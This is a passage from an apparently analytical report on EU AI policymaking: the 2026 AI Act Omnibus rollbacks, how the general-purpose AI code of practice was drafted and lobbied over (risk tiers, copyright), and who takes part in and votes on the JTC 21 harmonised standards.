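Other rollbacks passed, including the delay. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will escape the duties unless their providers modify them substantially. Employers and other deployers no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding. Machinery moved from the Act's high-risk rules to separate safety law. The groups worry most about this change in factories, where AI built into machines can set the pace of work and monitor workers. Machinery law deals with physical injury,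 and much of its link to the AI Act now depends on standards that nobody has written yet.

Parliament, the groups' main ally in 2023, proposed going much further than this by moving every product law, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, out of the high-risk rules. The Council's presidency reported no support among governments for such a radical change. It offered a compromise with four possible versions. The most generous would also move "some sectoral laws", with machinery as the example. Talks then broke down over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The deal of 7 May moved only machinery. EDRi and its partners blame pressure from industry and the German government, along with allies in both institutions.

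### Excluded from the draft, successful in the votes

The groups complained about how the Omnibus was prepared. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), published four days after the deal, ECNL objected that the Commission had prepared it in "reality check" meetings to which it invited mainly companies. The Commission had not consulted the Advisory Forum, which the Act provides for, because the forum did not yet exist. ECNL called the process a blow to public participation, but it also wrote that civil society "has been successful" in stopping the Commission's most dangerous proposal.

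Both can be true because the Commission shut the groups out when it wrote the draft, but Parliament and Council could still amend it afterwards. The groups' access cannot explain why one rollback failed and another passed, since it was equally poor for both. Nor did they obviously try harder on one than the other. ECNL says it opposed the delay from the beginning and considers it the most consequential change, but the delay still passed.

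The votes explain the pattern better. Council and Parliament had each restored the registration duty before they met to negotiate, so neither of the institutions that could adopt the Commission's deletion supported it. Neither opposed the delay. They disagreed on product laws, and the result was a compromise between their positions. Crediting Parliament alone would be wrong, because the Council adopted its position on registration five days before Parliament's committees voted, and governments defended the Act against Parliament on product laws.

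The groups may still have shaped those votes. EDRi and its partners say they "pushed hard" on registration, and ministers and members of Parliament presumably heard them. But the EU's data protection authorities had also raised concerns about the deletion in a joint opinion, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the Council's and Parliament's changes as in line with that opinion. Governments have reasons to listen to official regulators that don't apply to campaigners. Nobody has traced the restored clause to its source, and only the groups themselves name their campaign as the cause.

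Their influence on votes was limited. In June 2026 EDRi and its partners made their final request, asking members of Parliament to reject the whole deal. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). It would have passed easily even if every member who abstained had voted against it.

The groups recovered most of the registration duty that the Commission's proposal would have cut, but part of the duty in the 2024 Act was still lost. EDRi and its partners therefore warned against presenting "limited damage control as victories". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticizes the amendments, but because she thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She calls them "more cosmetic than real" and a way of buying time. Companies that wanted the duties gone have won a postponement,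 except in machinery.

An earlier case shows that a badly run consultation can still lead to a text that a civil society group largely approves of. When the Commission wrote guidelines on the Act's bans, it gave outsiders only four weeks to comment, as EDRi complained in *One year of the AI Act*. EDRi still thought the final guidelines generally put fundamental rights first and resolved some of the Act's key problems. Either four weeks were enough for the groups to make their case, or the Commission's officials already agreed with them.

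The impact assessment the groups won in 2023 is still untested. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025) sets out the new timetable, under which the rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, no deployer has to carry out the assessment, and nobody can check whether deployers will consult affected people without being required to.

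## Who shaped the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2025, more than two years before the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Providers must document these models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely across the EU. The voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties and gives companies that sign it a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Hundreds of organisations took part in drafting the code, but none had a vote on the text.

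### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models, ran the process, but thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report.

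The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the code was drafted. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the plenary online on 30 September. Participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside companies. The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each one after discussing it with the working groups and collecting written comments. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

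Participants normally had about two weeks to comment in writing. They had longer for the second draft, from 19 December to 15 January, but that period included Christmas. The AI Office received 427 submissions to its opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that suggestions adopted at that stage might not be in the final code.

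Access depended on who the participant was:

| Participants | Until March 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model providers | Drafts, working groups, written comments, and workshops with the chairs from 23 October 2024, before the first draft | Most reportedly received the full final text before publication |
| Civil society, rights holders, academics | Drafts, working groups, written comments, and one workshop for civil society after the third draft | No published draft |
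| Member states | Drafts, and meetings with the chairs through the AI Board, which represents governments | The Board assessed the finished code |
| European Parliament | Drafts and meetings with the chairs | Members complained that nobody had consulted them on late changes |

Members of Parliament said in a letter, which IAPP quoted in July 2025, that providers had seen the final text early. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar claim in June about a few leading American companies.

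Reported numbers of participants also differ. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants at the opening plenary. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. These totals probably measure different things, because one organisation could send several people.

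According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, 11% of participants represented civil society and nearly half came from industry. Few of the industry participants can have been model developers, because only about thirty companies, fifteen of them American, were on the reported list for the provider workshops. The rest included firms that build products on other companies' models and often want more disclosure from developers. Google was therefore right that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but no group could control the text through numbers, because the chairs decided the wording.

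### Risks to fundamental rights and children

According to Torchio and Goodger (2025), *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, the first draft of the code listed six systemic risks. CDT (2024) objected that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights.

In the second draft, the chairs divided the risks into two tiers. Providers had to treat the five in the first tier as systemic: large cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They only had to consider those in the second, which included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

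Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged in the weaker tier. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found the passage in confidential papers the companies had sent to member states. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the weaker tier, which they renamed "other types of risk for potential consideration". Under that draft, providers had to assess such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

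The matching passages show that the two companies coordinated, but not that the chairs acted on the companies' request. The chairs had their own reasons. They wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, and they thought harms to rights arose more clearly in the products built on a model than in the model itself. They also had a legal reason, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models.

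CDT and other organisations answered these arguments in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in April 2025. The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council. The signatories found that all but one of the company frameworks failed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully. They argued that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks even when product makers also have duties. They also rejected the narrow reading of "high-impact capabilities", and could cite the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. In March, those lawmakers had written to Virkkunen urging her "if necessary" to reject a code that failed to protect rights, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

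The letter exaggerated one of the changes. It objected to the third draft's "downgrading" of child abuse material and intimate images, but the chairs had already put both in the weaker tier in December. The third draft, in March, weakened the duty to consider them, but it moved only discrimination from one tier to the other.

The final text removed the optional tier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to the safety chapter to list the risks its model could pose, analyse them and decide which are systemic. Signatories must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The groups thus got rights and child protection back into the compulsory part of the process.

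They did not get discrimination back onto the list of risks that providers must always treat as systemic, which now consists of weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Suppose a model gives lower ratings to CVs with foreign-sounding names. Under the December draft, its provider would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, whatever its own analysis suggested. Under the final code, the provider must consider discrimination but can decide that it is not systemic, perhaps because weaker models show the same bias. The code then does not require the provider to test further for discrimination or bring in external evaluators to do so.

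The joint letter had asked for these risks to be on "the list of types of systemic risk". It is fairer to score this demand as partly rather than fully met. The final code lists fundamental rights under "Types of risks", but providers still decide whether harm to rights counts as systemic.

It is unclear how much the groups influenced the outcome, because the lawmakers made much the same demand in the same weeks. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But abolishing a tier of risks went beyond the minor changes the organisers had told civil society to expect.

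### Copyright

EU law already has the kind of opt-out that British creators opposed. Developers may copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The dispute over the code was about how hard developers must look for these opt-outs and what they must do about works that others have collected.

The table compares the second draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), and the final chapter published by the European Commission. Robots.txt is a file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect from a website.

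| Issue | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets from third parties | Seek assurances about copyright and check them, or examine samples | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to obey | Best efforts to obey agreed or widely used methods | Must obey agreed or widely used methods |
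| Piracy websites | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to avoid sites identified by courts or authorities | Must avoid sites identified as persistent infringers |
| Output that copies training works | Best efforts to prevent it | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of repeated copying | Proportionate technical safeguards |
| Complaints | About use of specific works | Only about breaches of the copyright section | Same limit, but providers must respond within a reasonable time |
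| Summary of copyright policy | Must publish | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish |

Technology companies gained most on the rules for third-party datasets. The first draft required providers to make copyright checks before signing a contract for such data, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Google and Microsoft complained that such measures would reverse the burden of proof. The chairs weakened the commitment in March and dropped it by July. The final text states only that copyright law still applies to works that third parties have scraped. An author whose book is in a third-party dataset therefore has to rely on that law, because the code does not commit developers to check.

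In the March draft, the chairs kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses, with an exception for models released under open-source licences. They weakened a separate commitment to stop models from reproducing the works they were trained on. Corporate Europe Observatory made one error in its account of the draft when it reported that the ban had become a promise of "reasonable efforts".

Rights holders recovered some ground in the last round. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* guide notes that the duty to obey opt-outs became stronger when the chairs removed the phrase "best efforts". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that the provisions on opt-outs and complaints had got worse, which also suggests that creators had gained. Rights holders had political allies too, including Spain, which was among the governments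 that called for a comprehensive revision of the March draft, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

Civil society was divided on copyright. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for users' rights, found the transparency duties in the March draft too weak but praised the draft for removing measures against output that resembles protected works. Creators wanted those measures, and a version of them returned in July.

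The writers' most important demand was outside the chairs' remit. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that authors needed a title-by-title list of the works used in training to complain or to check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The Act deals with public summaries of training data in a separate clause, and the AI Office was writing the template for those summaries itself. The European Commission's *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the survey form for the first draft, excluded the subject. Participants could comment on the template separately until 31 January 2025.

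### The charge of structural advantage

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that model providers had "structural advantages" from early in the process. They pointed to the providers' separate workshops and to how hard it was for anyone else to speak. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and others voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The writers' representative asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Sources also said the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but had not done so.

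Another complaint was about the three consultants that helped the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture, which works with several model providers, had bought Intellera, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The groups did not show that any summary had distorted a comment.

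The Commission had not answered the groups' questions when the groups published their report. It publicly justified the workshops by saying that providers were the "main addressees" of the code and attended these sessions in addition to the plenary. It also said that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. The chairs said they aimed to make the process as open as possible and that feedback had led to "substantial changes". With the third draft, they announced plans for extra workshops with civil society and with firms that use the models.

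There is a good argument for meeting providers separately, since only they know in detail how they test their models. But that does not explain why other participants never received the minutes, and it would not justify showing the final text only to providers, if the members of Parliament were right that this happened. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access in return.

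### Refusing to sign

Providers' better access mattered more because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. The American government sent the Commission a letter criticising the code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials judged the code's success by whether large American companies signed it, which gave those companies a reason to hold out. The organisations behind the joint letter also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code to win signatures.

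The companies' threat not to sign was weaker than it looked, because a provider that refuses must still comply with the Act and show that its own methods are good enough. The Commission can also approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU, although a committee of national experts could block this by a qualified majority. Nemitz and Oueslati therefore thought the Commission could adopt even a stricter code without the companies' signatures. The Commission's dependence on the companies was partly a political choice, at a time when it was promising to cut regulation and help European companies compete.

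The drafts are consistent with providers having considerable leverage but not control. Discrimination was removed from the compulsory list, the commitment on third-party datasets was deleted, and the chairs dropped a commitment to protect whistleblowers. But they kept external evaluations for the most capable models and strengthened some of the copyright duties. Among the largest companies, only Meta refused to sign, according to accounts by Torchio and Goodger and by Marcelin and Apraxine. The others accepted duties that their trade association had called excessive, so some of the earlier threats may have been bluffs.

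The companies' case included a legal argument that the code went beyond the Act, and Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) made a similar argument. The chairs may have cut some commitments because they found this persuasive rather than because they feared a refusal.

The AI Office also made some concessions outside the code. After publishing it, the office gave signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025 and promised them more lenient treatment in future proceedings.

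### Participants who found it worthwhile

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* gives the most favourable account by a participant. The organisation, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, contributed to all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final code. It had asked for standard documentation, external evaluations and incident reporting. On each of these subjects, the Act already imposed duties or the chairs had proposed measures early on. The organisation may therefore have succeeded partly because its requests were close to what the chairs intended.

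WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a more mixed assessment. The human rights group called the final version "more balanced" than earlier drafts and welcomed its broader treatment of systemic risk. But it thought the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests, and it criticised the closed meetings with industry. Because WITNESS had joined the protests against the third draft, its approval of some changes is better evidence that the last round helped civil society than praise from an organisation that had never objected.

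Torchio and Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, concluded that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully. But experts in the working groups told them that the process had become much less transparent around the third draft, when participants had the least time left to respond.

EU law sets no procedure for drafting codes of practice, so the Commission can run each one differently. Torchio and Goodger recommended official rules on transparency and fair representation, and hoped that the Commission would improve its procedure for the next code, on marking AI-generated content. The Commission kept the basic model for that code, with independent experts leading working groups through successive drafts. Without the recommended rules, the Commission still decides who gets a separate meeting and who sees the last draft.

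## Observers and voters in AI standards committees

National standards organisations vote on the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, whereas nobody voted on the code of practice. CEN and CENELEC write those standards in JTC 21, the joint committee they set up in June 2021. Unions, consumer groups and other organisations that speak for affected people can join its discussions, propose wording and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote.

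### How JTC 21 writes a standard

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the AI Act had passed. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, divides the drafting among five working groups.

In a working group, experts represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and "set the frame" for everyone else. The group then works by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does require that no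 important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges when the members have reached consensus.

National delegations make the strategic decisions in the full committee. The head of each delegation must present the position that the country's mirror committee has agreed, even if he or she disagrees with it. At the public enquiry, larger countries' votes carry more weight.

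The enquiry on JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, lasted twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith counted 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment alongside the national bodies (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). Members of the public could comment too, but the December 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* warned that some countries would close their consultations before the overall deadline.

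### What the Annex III organisations may do

The four Annex III organisations are ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, lists their rights to access working documents and to join any committee or working group.

| Stage | Who decides | What an Annex III organisation may do | What it may not do |
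| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting in a working group | Experts, by consensus | Send experts with the same rights as the others | Block a text alone |
| Full committee | National delegations | Attend as an observer | Vote |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, by weighted vote | Comment; submit a formal Opinion | Vote |
| Formal vote, if there is one | National bodies, by weighted vote | Comment; submit a formal Opinion | Vote |
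| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | Lobby the Commission | Decide |

The Opinion is the only right in the table that other participants lack. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had it since 2017 and SBS since September 2024. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, an organisation gives its Opinion by uploading a form to the voting platform stating whether it favours the draft. Every national body can read the form while the ballot is open. The Opinion does not count in the ballot. The committee must consider it afterwards but decides what, if anything, to do about it. An organisation that wants different wording still has to submit an ordinary comment.

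An Opinion could therefore help only if it persuaded a national body to change its vote. In its part of the slides, ETUC calls the right to give one "nice to have", with "limited teeth", and says it seldom uses it. ETUC could also seek votes by sending unionists into the national committees, but it says it does not have 34 experts, one for each country. It has between 14 and 17 to cover all the subjects on which it follows standards, including hairdressers' gloves, emergency stop buttons and wind turbines as well as AI.

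Money explains much of this. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission listed the average yearly grants for all standards work: €1.65 million to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. If ETUC spent its whole grant on its experts and nothing on staff or travel, each expert would receive about €22,000 to €26,000 a year. The Commission cites its own 2025 evaluation, which found that EU funding mostly covers the organisations' costs. But those are only the costs of work the organisations chose to take on. ETUC says that before joining a committee it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years, so poor funding also keeps it out of some committees.

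Sometimes unions would most like to have no standard at all, and participation cannot get them that either. ETUC's slides include international drafts on workforce allocation and performance management among their examples of where standard-setting should stop, because employers and unions settle such matters by negotiation. Observers can improve such drafts but cannot vote against them.

### ETSI and ISO

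ETSI, the third European standards organisation, writes standards for telecommunications and other digital technology. Companies join it directly and vote as members, so large foreign firms could influence European standards without going through a national committee. In 2022 the EU amended its standardisation regulation to end this for standards the Commission requests. Only national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept such a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard.

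The reform made ETSI's voting on these standards resemble CEN and CENELEC's. It took votes from companies but gave none to unions or consumers, who still depend on national bodies in which industry is usually the largest group. It also did not reassure the Commission enough to include ETSI in the request on AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU reportedly believed that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI.

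Access is harder at ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. An Annex III organisation has no automatic place on their joint AI committee, SC 42. It can apply for liaison status, which lets it attend, comment and nominate experts, but not vote. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part at both the European and international levels would require an organisation to double its resources.

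The international committee matters because JTC 21 borrows from it. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. It could identify the editors of seven of those documents, and six worked for companies. A consumer expert who joins only the European committee may therefore be commenting on wording that company employees already settled in a committee the expert could not attend.

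### Two counts of the same committee

Participants in JTC 21 promise not to reveal who else attends or who employs them, and CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list. Two groups have tried to count the members anyway, with apparently opposite results.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to belong to JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched its own questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

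Much of the difference comes from how the two counts group people. The LinkedIn sample includes 36 people from academia and civil society, and another 29 who fit none of the groups Corporate Europe Observatory named. If all 29 worked for public authorities or for themselves, the questionnaire's four categories would cover 65 of the 143 people, or 45%. Consultants may explain the rest of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because nobody knows who their clients are, but a self-employed consultant could reasonably answer "independent". If seven of the 24 consultants did so, the four categories would cover 72 people, just over half, and both results could be true of the same committee.

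The samples differ too. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least a quarter of them. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their membership, since mentioning a committee on their profiles can win them clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias of this kind. The questionnaire probably had the opposite bias, because people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer questions about it. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many had answered. Its view also changed between the two counts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written before the questionnaire, the Commission accepted that industry was still the majority.

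Neither count measures who can shape a standard. In the questionnaire's grouping, a professor who attends twice a year counts the same as a company expert who attends every meeting. An official of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. The counts also don't cover voters. Few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, but the published memberships are closer to Corporate Europe Observatory's sample than to the questionnaire's result. In France, industry holds more than half the places and civil society 4%. In Britain, two of 89 members come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 come from industry.

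Companies with offices in several countries can also join several national committees. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and then turned out to have the same line manager. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the positions their national committees had agreed on, but a head of delegation usually has time to influence those positions too. For a union federation with one seat in Brussels to do the same, its national members would each have to pay for a seat at home.

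### Looking for a changed clause

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the best place to look for signs of influence because it was the first of JTC 21's AI Act standards to be approved. It sets out the procedures a provider needs to show that its high-risk systems comply with the Act. SBS convenes the working group that wrote it, and ETUC and ANEC say they contributed.

In June 2025 the committee held internal ballots on the quality management draft and a companion draft on risk management. ETUC's task force met on 13 June and sent the working group consolidated comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the working group agreed unanimously on the quality management text on 14 October. After the public enquiry, CEN and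 CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026.

None of these accounts identifies a clause that ETUC asked for, whether or not the drafters adopted it. The newsletters report each draft's progress but refer readers to their national standards bodies for details because the projects are confidential. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with "advocating for clear requirements" from the beginning, but any participant could make the same claim. An outsider therefore cannot show that the drafters accepted or rejected any request from an affected group's representatives. Preference attainment cannot be calculated either, because there is no public list of demands to measure it against.

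Comparing drafts would show only a little about ETUC's influence. Greece's standards body posted the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), so anyone who buys the approved standard can see what changed after October 2025. But ETUC had commented four months earlier, and any points the drafters accepted over the summer would already be in the October text and look like part of the original. The unanimous agreement is also hard to interpret, because ETUC's experts may have accepted the draft because it met their concerns or because they saw no use in opposing everyone else.

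The risk management standard matters more to affected people because it will guide how providers identify and reduce harm. By December 2025 the working group was finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. ETUC did not report who had made them or how many succeeded. It did report that, to finish sooner, the group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up again as a separate project in 2026. Providers that follow the standard before the catalogue exists will have less guidance on which harms to look for. This may affect small firms as much as workers. Nobody has said publicly whose contributions the group set aside.

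Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in working groups. That is plausible, because experts from Annex III organisations have the same rights there as company experts, and a good argument can persuade people who have no strong view. Technologists reported similar gains in other committees to the Ada Lovelace Institute. But the participants had a motive to believe their time was well spent, and confidentiality rules stop them from offering proof.

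Representatives of affected groups have had more visible success in changing how the committee works. SBS and ETUC proposed the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. The group has produced a questionnaire, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and proposals for making the committee more inclusive. ANEC has also published a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. These efforts give outsiders more information and may bring in more experts, but they do not change what a provider must do.

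Of the offices that Annex III organisations hold in JTC 21, SBS's convenorship is the most powerful, because the convenor manages discussion of the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies. But SBS speaks for small firms, many of which will have to follow those standards, and a convenor is supposed to be neutral. Its position is evidence that a publicly funded organisation can gain influence in a committee that large companies dominate, but not that workers or job applicants have gained any.

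### The Commission's observers

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 either. Seven of its officials are registered as "European Counsellors", who attend as observers, explain the Act and, according to the Commission, take no part in drafting. Formally, this resembles ETUC's position in the full committee, but the drafters have to listen to the Commission because it can refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Without that citation, following the standard gives companies no presumption of compliance.

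The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside organisations, shows how this power works. According to an expert who sat on both the European and international committees, American companies pushed hard for the European committee, JTC 21, to use it as the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, which would have benefited firms that already followed it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor on quality management.

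The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, mainly because the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company learns that the CV-screening software it sells marks down older applicants. Under the standard's definition, it might weigh the chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity against the money it would lose by withdrawing the product. Under the Act, it has to reduce the harm to the applicants. The Commission also found that the two systems had different overall aims.

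JTC 21 then wrote its own standard, reusing international wording line by line where it fitted. The argument had delayed the start of that work by more than a year. The Commission's ruling contributed to the result, but experts on the committee also thought the international standard a poor fit. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, said it dealt with organisations and their processes while the Act dealt with products. The experts faced a coalition with many votes, but the Commission's position meant that winning a vote would not have been enough for those companies. The companies still got part of what they wanted, since JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate enquiry from November 2025, for adoption as an ordinary European standard alongside EN 18286.

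The Commission has intervened in other drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Later that year, the Commission told the cybersecurity group what it had to improve for its draft to qualify, and the drafting team began what ETUC's December newsletter called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". These are the clearest documented cases of an observer changing an AI standard. In November 2025 the Commission also announced that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, so its objections now reach the drafters before the national bodies vote.

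An affected group could use this power by persuading the Commission that a draft falls short of the Act. The Commission says it consults the Annex III organisations directly at various steps, including before it sends a request for standards. It has refused to publish a standard before, as in ANEC's lifts example. But the Commission says it may only check a standard against the law and the request, and may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. So a union can make this argument about a duty in the Act, such as human oversight, but not about one that the negotiators took out, such as a duty to consult the people a system will affect.

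If a standard is poor, the Commission may also issue guidance or write its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to write them. Once a standard has been cited, the Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This gives groups with allies in the Parliament another chance to contest a standard, although companies may already be using it by then.

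### Speed against participation

The Commission has also pressed the committee, JTC 21, to go faster. The acceleration measures of October 2025 let it skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and gave six badly delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts. Two weeks earlier, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards had postponed new projects outside the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

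These measures limit Annex III organisations at the two stages where they can do most. They have the same rights as anyone else in a working group, but the drafting group returns its text to the working group only "for information and final comments". Skipping the formal vote also removes their second chance to submit an Opinion. The enquiry remains, but the committee has promised to publish after a positive vote, so it has little reason to reopen a clause because a union objects. An expert from ANEC or ETUC who was already active could join the drafting group, so the effect depends heavily on whom the committee chose, and it has not published the names.

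CEN-CENELEC said it had consulted the Annex III organisations before deciding and that the enquiry kept the process open. Some experts in the working groups raised concerns. According to ETUC's newsletter, the JTC 21 chair wrote an implementation plan that took these into account, but the newsletter did not list the concerns or the changes. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that some large companies welcomed delay because they preferred international standards. If so, a faster procedure might help affected groups in one way, by leaving less time to weaken a European draft.

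The quality management standard appears not to have taken the shortcut of skipping the formal vote. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, after the enquiry, so the committee had a chance to act on the enquiry comments before publication. The entry marked the standard "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date it came into force, but a standard gains its legal effect under the Act only when the Commission cites it.

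There is less reason to rush the standards than there was in October 2025, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC could hold a formal vote on the remaining drafts and still publish most of them before companies need them, unless the work is delayed much further.

### The Ombudsman's decision

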